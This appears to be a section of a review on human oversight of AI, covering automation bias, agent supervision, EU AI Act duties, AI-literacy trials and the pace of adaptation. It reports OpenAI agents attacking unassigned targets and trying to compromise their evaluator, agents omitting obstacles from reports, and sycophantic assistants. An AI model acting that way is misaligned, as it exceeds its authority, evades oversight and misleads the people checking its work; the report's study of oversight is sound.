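A supervisor can also check the AI's work and still miss an error. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too readily on an automated system's output. It leads to errors of commission, as when a pharmacist approves a wrong dose because the software recommended it. It also leads to errors of omission, as when she misses a dangerous combination of drugs because no warning appeared. In a 2010 review of research on older kinds of automation, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

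Errors become harder to catch as they become rarer. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation often leaves people to watch for failures, even though nobody can concentrate for long on a display where little happens.

Rare errors also give people little to learn from. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term *calibration debt* for a growing mismatch between how much people rely on an AI and how much they should. They argue that satisfactory everyday use increases reliance, while severe failures may be too rare to correct it. The paper presents a framework without new measurements, but arithmetic supports this point. If an AI makes a serious error once in every 1,000 outputs, someone who reviews 100 of them has a 90% chance of seeing none, and still an 82% chance if an update doubles the error rate. Even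 with the clear feedback that helped people learn in experiments, the reviewer would probably not notice the change.

A better AI can still reduce the number of errors that go unnoticed, even if people check its work less carefully. If an update halves the number of errors, more will go unnoticed only if the share that people miss more than doubles. Complacency is therefore most dangerous where human checking used to work well. A careful reviewer who missed 20 errors out of 100 could become complacent and miss 25 out of 50, but a reviewer who already missed 85 out of 100 can miss at most 50 out of 50.

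### Does understanding the system help?

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who understand how an AI works supervise it better. The 48 participants knew little about AI writing assistants. Each had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer-service job, using an assistant that suggested ways to continue the text. The researchers had the software add a spelling or grammatical mistake to two of every five suggestions.

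Half the participants watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the assistant worked, for example that a language model generates a list of suggestions, which the software then filters. A short quiz confirmed that the second group understood the assistant better. Rismani and colleagues predicted that this group would supervise the assistant more closely and write better letters.

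The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions, what share they accepted or how much they edited them. But the group that had learned how the assistant worked made more errors per word in their letters, as counted by Grammarly, a moderate difference of 0.67 standard deviations. That group also accepted more of the flawed suggestions per word written. The two groups' letters were about equally good in relevance, flow and tone.

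Rismani and colleagues suggest that people who felt they understood the assistant may have trusted it too much. This is plausible, because the extra material explained how the assistant produced its suggestions, which would not help anyone predict when a suggestion would be wrong. Hearing that the software filtered the suggestions may even have reassured people.

The evidence that understanding did harm is weak, however. The analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct it for multiple comparisons. Native English speakers made up 67% of the group that saw the short video and 42% of the other. The researchers found no significant effect of native language on how many flawed suggestions people accepted, but with only 48 people they could easily have missed one. The difference was reversed in their pilot with eight people, where 11% of the suggestions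 accepted by those who knew how the assistant worked were flawed, compared with 22% for the others. The study is better evidence that explaining how a system works does not reliably improve oversight.

Participants also had an easier job than many people who supervise AI. Most of them noticed that the assistant made mistakes, and they could correct a misspelled word without special knowledge. A lawyer who reviews an AI's summary of a contract may have to read the whole contract to find out what the summary left out.

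### Supervising agents

An agent can take hundreds of steps to finish a task, so its supervisor must decide whether to approve each step or let it work and intervene when necessary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervised Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. At that time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings.

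Newer users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the work, but have moved from approving each action to monitoring and stepping in. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more skeptical, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

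The rise in interruptions does not show that people became more watchful, because a shift toward automatic approval could also cause it. Someone who approves each action can stop Claude by refusing permission, so she has little need to interrupt. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when approval is automatic. If the share of sessions with automatic approval grows from 20% to 40%, and all sessions have the same number of turns, interruptions will rise from 5% to 9% of turns. This matches Anthropic's figures, although people's attentiveness in the example stays the same.

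People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety. In 32% of cases they wanted to correct Claude or give it missing technical information, but in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they had enough help to continue on their own. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also unusual, and may have supervised Claude differently from the start.

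Requiring users to approve every action does not seem to be a very effective safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. That figure alone is weak evidence, since most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve almost all of them. A more informative test used 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

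Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most manual approvals with automated checks, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Those who had seen 50 requests may have differed from the rest, perhaps by working faster. Still, a developer working on their own project would have to be several times as attentive as the testers to catch even half of such commands.

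Under the checking rule, if the burden of a check is a tenth of the loss from an error, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors should check only when the AI is less than about 26% reliable. A reviewer who catches 5% should never check. Reading a single command is a burden far smaller than a tenth of the damage a dangerous one could do, so some of these checks are still worthwhile. But asking for too many may wear out reviewers' attention and make the checks less useful. An approval system designed for an unreliable agent could work less well once the agent rarely makes mistakes, because users get used to saying yes.

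People examine plans more critically. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Many of these users may want something different, but they are at least reading the plan. This supports having people review a few important decisions rather than hundreds of small ones.

Letting an agent work without step-by-step approval isn't necessarily complacent. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Checking less is the right response to an agent that has become more reliable. People would be complacent if they stopped approving actions and didn't monitor the work either. Researchers could test for this by inserting dangerous actions into sessions with and without step-by-step approval, then comparing how many of those actions people stop.

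Anthropic's results may not apply to other kinds of work. Programmers can test an agent's code and can usually review it before anyone uses it. In law or medicine, checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it.

### Relying on an agent's own reports

Supervisors who no longer follow each step depend more on what the agent reports. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. These questions help supervisors if they come at the right moments, but the data cannot show whether they do.

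An agent's report could also leave out an obstacle that blocked its work, such as a missing file, and an update could make such omissions more common. Suppose an obstacle spoils one task in ten, and the old agent mentions it 90% of the time. When the old agent's report mentions no obstacle, the chance that one has spoiled the work is only 1.1%. If the new agent mentions obstacles 60% of the time, that chance rises to 4.3%. If accepting spoiled work is 50 times as bad as having to check a task, a supervisor should check whenever the chance is above 2%. She should therefore accept the old agent's work when it reports no obstacle, but check the new agent's. If her understanding lags behind the update, she will trust the new agent's reports too much, even if it is better than the old one at everything except reporting problems.

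### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act will make human oversight a legal requirement for *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in certain products. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. Overseers must be able to:

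- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and detect unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene or stop it safely.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an organization that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

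None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

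It will be harder to ensure that overseers understand a system's limitations than to give them a stop button and the authority to press it. People struggle to spot a language model's mistakes, and what they learn about a system may stop being true after an update. The law requires effective oversight for as long as a system is in use, so instructions written for its launch may not be enough.

The AI Act's provision on automation bias requires less than it seems to, because people can know about the bias and still be subject to it. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a developer can warn a caseworker not to rely too much on the AI, but her employer decides how much time she has for each file. The employer's duty to provide the "necessary support" could cover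 this if regulators interpret it to include time.

The evidence suggests that people can provide useful oversight when they review a few decisions that they understand and have time to consider. It gives little reason to expect them to catch rare errors in a long series of routine approvals, even if they are trained and have full authority to object.

It will also be hard to tell whether an organization's oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific requirements. An inspector could confirm that an overseer exists and has completed a course, but this would not show whether she catches errors. If the AI makes one serious error in 1,000 cases, the inspector would need about 50,000 cases to see how she handles 50 errors. Planting 50 errors among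 her ordinary cases, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, would show this much sooner.

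## Which remedies improve users' judgement

Planted errors show how many mistakes a supervisor catches, but someone who rejected every answer would catch them all. A remedy for poor judgement has to help people accept right answers as well as reject wrong ones. Researchers can test this by measuring what share of right answers and what share of wrong answers people accept.

### Why less trust is not enough

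Take an AI that is right 80% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time alone, on hard and easy questions alike. She accepts 95% of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, and works out the rest herself. If a blanket warning cuts her acceptance to 75%, she gets fewer answers right. She would get more right if she became equally sceptical overall but mostly rejected answers that were wrong:

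| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 95% | 95% | 95% | 79% |
| Blanket warning | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Remedy that helps her spot errors | 85% | 35% | 75% | 83% |

Accepting everything would give 80%, so only the last row improves on not thinking about the answers at all.

More generally, let *p* be the AI's accuracy and *u* the user's own. If a remedy lowers her acceptance of right answers by *x* and of wrong answers by *y*, joint accuracy changes by

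(1 − p) × u × y − p × (1 − u) × x

The user gains when she rejects a wrong answer and finds the right one, and loses when she rejects a right answer and gets it wrong herself. In the example, *y* must be more than 2.7 times *x* for the remedy to help. If the AI is more accurate, she must be more selective about which answers she rejects. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, *y* must be more than 12.7 times *x*.

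Other measures can mislead. Palod and colleagues report "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which depends on the AI's accuracy as well as on users' judgement. It was 40.9% in their best group, in an experiment where half the AI's answers were wrong. If the same people accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers from an AI with 95% accuracy, their false trust would be 3.5%, although their judgement would be no better.

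Even the two rates don't show whether a user can replace an answer she rejects. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) therefore also measures how often a user's feedback leads the model to correct its mistake.

### Explanations

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, the group that saw arguments for and against each answer judged the answers best. They accepted 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones, compared with 61% and 53% for people who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues describe these arguments as the only type of explanation that improved both rates, but a summary of the model's reasoning also improved both, by smaller amounts.

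People who saw the model's full reasoning accepted about 8 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong answers than people who saw arguments on both sides. When half the answers are wrong, these differences cancel out. For the user whose AI is right 80% of the time, joint accuracy would be one to two points higher with the full reasoning. Two-sided arguments are more useful when the AI is often wrong or when accepting an error is especially harmful.

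Asking users which explanations they find helpful would be a poor way to choose among them. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

An explanation may help more if it gives people something to check. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones.

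Explaining an AI's general logic before people start using it may also help. *Knowing (not) to know* describes two experiments in which experts could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Those who had first seen explanations of how the AI made its predictions were better at judging their own knowledge. But people may be able to learn and apply the logic of a system that makes one kind of prediction, whereas learning how a writing assistant worked did not help people supervise it.

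### Answering first

Another approach makes people think before they see the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such designs with 199 people, including one that asked them to answer first. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer helps because disagreement shows a user where to look for errors. If she gets 60 of 100 four-option questions right, the AI gets 80 right, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 51 answers, of which only about 3 are wrong. About 17 of the AI's 20 errors are among the other 49, so she can concentrate her checking there. She shouldn't just prefer her own answer when they disagree, because the AI will be right in 32 of those cases and she in 12.

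But she has to answer all 100 questions herself, which may take more time than the AI saves. The method also works less well if she and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

Later research gives some support to working alone first. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, people received varying amounts of help with memory and judgement while making diagnostic decisions. Those with no help judged their own accuracy best. People with a realistic view of their own ability are better placed to decide when to defer to an AI.

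A user can influence a chatbot's advice by telling it her own answer, a problem the 2021 designs did not have. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, then discussed the problem with an AI assistant. People with worse rankings got worse advice, because the AI tended to repeat their mistakes. All the participants made a ranking first, so the study can't show whether doing so helped. But it suggests that a user who answers first should keep her answer to herself until she has seen the AI's.

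### Telling people about an AI's limits

A developer could tell users where its system is weak. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with a representative British sample of 418 people. Participants rated an AI's predictions about 15 skin lesions, some of which were melanomas. Each prediction came with a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it.

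Five groups received different introductions. One saw no examples of predictions. Another saw one confident and one unconfident prediction, and learned that slightly rotating or blurring a picture could greatly change the result. Despite this warning, that group rated its trust in the predictions at about 73 out of 100, compared with 67 for the group that saw no examples.

The warning itself may have had no effect. A third group saw the same kinds of examples without the warning. Its trust was only about 2 points lower than the warned group's, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Seeing examples, or getting more information of any kind, could explain most of the difference.

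Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introductions the researchers gave them. The set of 15 cases each person saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust and the AI's performance, while the introductions explained about 3%. Much of the 31% could be arithmetic. If everyone rated their trust at 70, people whose AI was right 70% of the time would look perfectly calibrated, and people whose AI was right 50% of the time would be 20 points off. The set of cases explained only 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

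People's calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either, but they never learned which lesions were melanomas. They also rated their trust instead of accepting or rejecting predictions, so the experiment did not measure either of the two rates. A warning about blurred pictures would be most useful to someone who could reject predictions about those pictures and accept the rest.

### Showing what happens inside the model

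A chatbot's behaviour can drift during a long conversation. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) tried to make this drift visible by displaying information from the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

The researchers chose six traits, including empathy, toxicity and *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. For each trait, they instructed a small Llama model to show it in some responses and its opposite in others. They averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a list of numbers, *v*, that represents the trait. If *a* is the model's activations at the end of a user's message, the score for the trait is

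s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

The score is higher when the activations point more strongly in the direction of the trait.

In the experiment, 246 people chatted with the model for ten minutes and then rated its behaviour on the six traits. Some saw no scores, some saw a chart based only on the model's initial instructions, and some saw a chart that changed after every message. People who saw either chart gave ratings 0.36 standard deviations closer to the model's average scores than people who saw none. Ratings from people who saw the changing chart were 0.32 standard deviations closer than ratings from people who saw the fixed one. Only people without a chart became more confident that they could predict the model's behaviour.

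These modest gains are hard to interpret, because the researchers judged people's ratings against the same kind of scores that the charts displayed. Participants who trusted the chart would do well even if it was wrong. One participant ignored the chart, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest rating for empathy. The chatbot's empathy score had been negative throughout, so this rating counted as a large error. But a reader's opinion may be a better measure of whether a reply is kind than the model's activations.

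Sycophancy may be especially hard to display. When the researchers wrote messages designed to make the assistant more sycophantic, its sycophancy score rose by only 0.06, compared with 0.66 for empathy. The assistant may hardly have changed, or the score may not have reflected the change.

A reliable display would have a great advantage over a user's memory because it would describe the model she is using now. But the developer would have to calculate and test the traits again for each new model. The participants also did not have to decide whether to follow the chatbot's advice, so the display's effect on reliance is unknown.

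### AI literacy

*AI literacy* means understanding what AI can do, where it fails and how to use it well. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) found that people who said they knew more about AI were worse at judging their own performance with it. In the study, 246 people tried to solve 20 logic problems with GPT-4o. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5 right. People in an earlier study without AI averaged 9.5. A second study of 452 people, who could earn money for accurate estimates, had similar results.

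The link with literacy was weak. Technical understanding had a correlation of 0.21 with overestimation, so it accounted for about 4% of the variation. Participants also rated their own understanding, and people who rate their knowledge generously may rate their test results generously too. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a mismatch between self-reported literacy and objective tests of it.

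In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who played the part of a language model in training later rated their AI literacy higher than a control group did. But trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, which had both learned about AI's limitations.

Two trials measured what school students did after training. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian students to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, its risks and how to use it. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave French students a two-hour workshop. Two days later, the students solved science problems with a chatbot and could use a suggested prompt or write their own. Half the suggested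 prompts left out important information.

| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia: right ChatGPT answers accepted | 81% | 63% |
| Estonia: wrong ChatGPT answers accepted | 56% | 49% |
| France: good prompts accepted | 79% | 74% |
| France: bad prompts accepted | 67% | 52% |

The Estonian text significantly reduced students' acceptance of right answers but not of wrong ones, although the trial was small and could have missed a real benefit. Students still felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it.

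In both Estonian groups, students who rejected a wrong answer from ChatGPT found the right one only 32% of the time. Those who rejected a right answer could not get the puzzle right, because the software removed ChatGPT's answer from the options. Even if they had also succeeded 32% of the time, the longer text would still have lowered the share of puzzles students got right from about 51% to 46%.

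More time to think might not have solved this. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones.

The French workshop looks more promising, perhaps because students practised judging and improving prompts. Among students who accepted a bad prompt, 59% of those who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up question on average, compared with 28% of the others. Attendees' final scores were also modestly higher. But the workshop's effects on good and bad prompts did not differ statistically significantly, so it may have made students warier of all suggestions. The two groups, 116 students in total, may also have differed in other ways, because the school assigned whole classes by timetable and 27 students who attended the workshop missed the test and were not analysed.

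Training can improve people's judgement on a narrow task. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a 30-minute course on spotting AI-generated images. The course raised analysts' overall accuracy from 72% to about 82% and made them less likely to mistake a real photograph for a fake. Spotting AI-generated images is a different skill from deciding whether to follow an AI's advice.

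### How long training stays useful

Training can become harmful as AI improves, even if people remember it perfectly. Consider a course that lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 15 points and of right answers by 5, close to the workshop's effect on prompts. For a user who is right 60% of the time alone, the formula gives:

| AI's accuracy | Change in joint accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | +3.5 points |
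| 80% | +0.2 points |
| 95% | −1.5 points |

With the most accurate AI, wrong answers are so rare that catching more of them no longer makes up for the right answers a trained user rejects. A course designed for an older model can therefore leave people underestimating its successor.

None of these trials tested people again after the AI had changed, so they can't show how quickly the lessons go out of date. Some lessons should last longer than others. The Estonian text included screenshots of ChatGPT's mistakes, which a newer model might not make, and visible flaws in AI-generated images may disappear with the next image generator. Checking whether an answer addresses the question will probably stay useful, although it could take more time than it is worth if the answers almost always do.

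### Article 4 of the AI Act

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act requires developers and professional users of AI to take measures on AI literacy, but not to show that these measures help people rely on AI more appropriately. The requirement applies whether or not the system is high-risk. According to 9am.works, it covers even a freelancer who drafts a client proposal with an AI assistant.

The original wording, reproduced on SpringLex's *Article 4 AI literacy* page, required organizations to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". The measures had to suit the staff's knowledge and experience, the setting and the people the AI would affect.

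In July 2026 the European Union softened this duty through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Organizations must now take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, but the law sets no specific level of literacy, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that training is not optional, although employers do not have to guarantee that every individual becomes competent. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), calls this an "obligation of means", which requires effort rather than a particular result. The European Commission and national governments must help, for instance by publishing practical examples.

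There seems to be no published evidence on whether Article 4 has changed how people rely on AI. The training trials suggest it could help or do harm, depending on what employers teach. A short text like the Estonian one might count as an effort to support AI literacy, even though that text led students to reject more correct answers.

An employer could test whether training improves staff's judgement by asking them to judge a mixture of right and wrong answers from the model they use, before and after the training. If 30 employees each judged 20 right and 20 wrong answers, they would make 600 judgements of each kind, six times as many as each group made in the experiment by Palod and colleagues. After a major update to the model, the employer could repeat the test with new answers to see whether the training still helps.

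## Whether society can adapt at the pace of release

An employer can retest its staff whenever a model changes, but schools, courts and governments adapt more slowly. A teacher who discovers that a chatbot can write a passable history essay may change the homework she sets within a week, while the exam board takes years to change the qualification. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027, by which time developers will have replaced their models many times.

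### Cultural lag and Collingridge's dilemma

The American sociologist William Ogburn coined the term *cultural lag* in *Social Change* (1922) for the delay between a change in technology and the changes in law, custom and institutions that it requires. One of his examples was factory machinery, which injured many workers. American states took decades to guarantee compensation to injured workers, who until then usually had to prove that their employer was at fault.

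Critics object that Ogburn described technology as changing first and society as adapting to it, when laws and customs also influence which technologies people build. The idea also assumes there is one right way to catch up. A school that bans chatbots may not understand them yet, or may understand them well and want its pupils to practise writing.

David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a society can easily change it but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge noted that an early British royal commission on the motor car worried most about the dust that cars raised from untarred roads. He advised preferring choices that are easy to reverse.

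The main objection to Collingridge's dilemma is that knowledge and control are both matters of degree. Developers can learn something from tests before release, and governments can still act late. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that pedestrian accidents and smoking in the United Kingdom both rose and later fell, although society took decades to act on what it knew about smoking. Cars also changed much more slowly than AI does, so a speed limit written for one year's cars still made sense for the next year's.

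### Learning through release

OpenAI's answer, set out in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), is *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a series of gradually stronger systems instead of building a very powerful one in private and then releasing it. Gradual release lets people experience the benefits and drawbacks, and gives governments time to write rules. Mistakes should also do less damage with an early, weaker system than with a later one. If this works, it eases Collingridge's dilemma, because society learns about the harm while the technology is still easy to change.

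The best evidence for iterative deployment is that developers miss obvious problems when they test in private. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give two examples in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The early Bing chatbot known as "Sydney" behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers evidently hadn't expected people to have. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. Neither failure did much harm, and both were easy to see once the public had access.

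### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor believe society has more time to adapt than the pace of new models suggests. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and *adoption*, when people and organizations start using those products. Each stage has its own speed limit. A hospital that buys an AI system still has to test it, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. American factories had electric power for nearly 40 years before it raised productivity much, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work.

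They argue that adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. They listed about 50 uses of software that makes predictions about individuals, such as who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Hospitals had good reason to be wary of a newer tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in its developer's tests, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but it missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals.

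The sepsis tool also shows the risk of learning about a system by releasing it. Doctors found out that the tool was unreliable only after hospitals had begun using it on patients.

### The case for slowing down

Advocates of a slowdown think AI now improves faster than anyone can learn to manage it. In September 2026 they gained an unlikely ally in Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, builds some of the most capable models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to slow AI's improvement so that work on preventing its risks could keep up.

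*Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Amodei gave two main reasons for a slowdown. The first was that AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*, which he said had begun at Anthropic and across the industry. The second was an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had told them to attack, and tried to compromise the system that was evaluating them.

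Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes the three steps. First, AI companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. The last and hardest step would be an agreement that included authoritarian governments.

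OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk said they agreed with Amodei, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called the direction correct. Others doubt that anyone can control the pace. Das (2026), in *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*, quotes the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie, who thinks people who believe they can control it are "just deluding themselves". Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, expects competition between businesses and between the United States and China to keep development going.

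In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also complains about slow institutions, comparing governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. But he wants extra time mainly for developers. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) quotes him as saying that another year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Safer models would help everyone, but people such as judges and head teachers would still need to learn what AI can do.

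### What adapting would involve

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI without changing which abilities it has or how widely they spread. They compare this to adjusting to climate change, as opposed to cutting carbon emissions. Society can make a harmful use less likely, stop it from succeeding, or limit the damage afterwards. Two of their examples show the difference:

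| | Criminals use AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff | AI makes high-stakes decisions without effective oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the harmful use | Make staff's contact details harder to find | Limit automation until the systems prove trustworthy |
| Defend against it | Train staff, flag suspicious emails and restrict access to sensitive files | Require human oversight and audit decisions |
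| Remedy the damage | Plant false documents so that thieves cannot rely on what they steal | Remove the AI from its role and share reports of the incident |

Several weak measures can together prevent most of a harm. If each of three measures stops half of the harm that reaches it, only an eighth remains. But this works only if each measure does what its designers expect, and some don't. Human oversight, for example, failed when most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

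Bernardi and colleagues say society must keep repeating three steps: identify the risks, choose responses, then carry them out and measure whether they work. The last step has barely begun. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to make society more resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested, with little concrete evidence that most measures work.

The steps also take time. If a government needed 18 months to complete them, the length of task that AI agents can manage would grow 32-fold before it finished, at METR's latest rate of doubling every 3.6 months. Some responses would still be useful. For example, restricting access to sensitive files helps against almost any attacker. But a rule that named particular tasks as too hard for AI would probably be out of date.

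### Whether harm waits for adoption

Surveys show that AI is spreading quickly if they count users, and much less quickly if they count how much people use it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) gives these figures for American adults:

| | April 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI daily in personal life | 14% | 21% |
| Never use AI in personal life | 51% | 38% |
| Use AI daily at work | 15% | 23% |
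| Never use AI at work | 58% | 45% |

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, although a change in the question accounts for some of the difference. That is a large rise in a short time, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, while it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. That share of work hours could stay small even if more people used AI daily. If 23% of workers used it for one hour of an eight-hour day, it would take up less than 3% of all work hours.

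However, hours of use are becoming a worse measure because an agent can work while its user does something else. Few people use agents regularly yet. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a global PwC survey in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used agents that often.

Slow adoption delays some harms more than others. An AI can't replace a firm's accountants, or leave them out of practice, until the firm starts using it. But Kapoor and Narayanan, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organizations to adopt anything. They think the danger from misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. Defenders may well be slower, since a hospital, unlike a criminal, needs approval and a budget to replace its software. The attacks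 by OpenAI's agents didn't depend on adoption either, because they happened while the company was evaluating the agents.

Recursive self-improvement could make adoption matter less. The blog post *Lab vs. Life*, from Second Thoughts, traces much of the disagreement to where people expect progress to happen. Those who expect a sudden change imagine AI improving itself in a laboratory, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to improve through contact with real users, which takes time. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepts that a discontinuity such as self-improvement could overturn their framework, but doubts that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

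Amodei says self-improvement has begun, but AI could speed up research without causing a sudden jump. Search Engine Journal's *MIT, Anthropic & OpenAI Sent The Same Warning* reports that Jack Clark, one of Amodei's co-founders at Anthropic, expects AI to keep improving fast but to move through the economy more slowly and messily than the industry assumes. One can therefore consistently believe that offices will take decades to change and that cyberattacks could get much worse next year.

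### Whether small, frequent releases help

The earlier model of lag gives some support to OpenAI's preference for small steps. Suppose that an AI's success rate improves by 12 points a year, and that a user closes a quarter of the gap between her belief and its true success rate each month. The developer could release the improvement one point at a time or save it for a single release each year. Once the pattern has settled, monthly measurements of how far she underestimates the released system would show:

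| | Monthly releases | One release a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 4 points | 4 points |
| Largest gap | 4 points | 12.4 points |
| Smallest gap | 4 points | 0.5 points |

Releasing AI in small steps does not change how much people misjudge it on average, but it prevents large misjudgements. Small releases are therefore better if large misjudgements do disproportionate harm, for example when a bank discovers too late that criminals can imitate its customers' voices.

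But the model leaves out the effort of relearning where a system fails. Twelve updates a year could disrupt a doctor's work twelve times, and if the updates were silent, she would not know to look for new mistakes. Frequent releases are probably better for the public's general impression of AI than for professionals who depend on one system.

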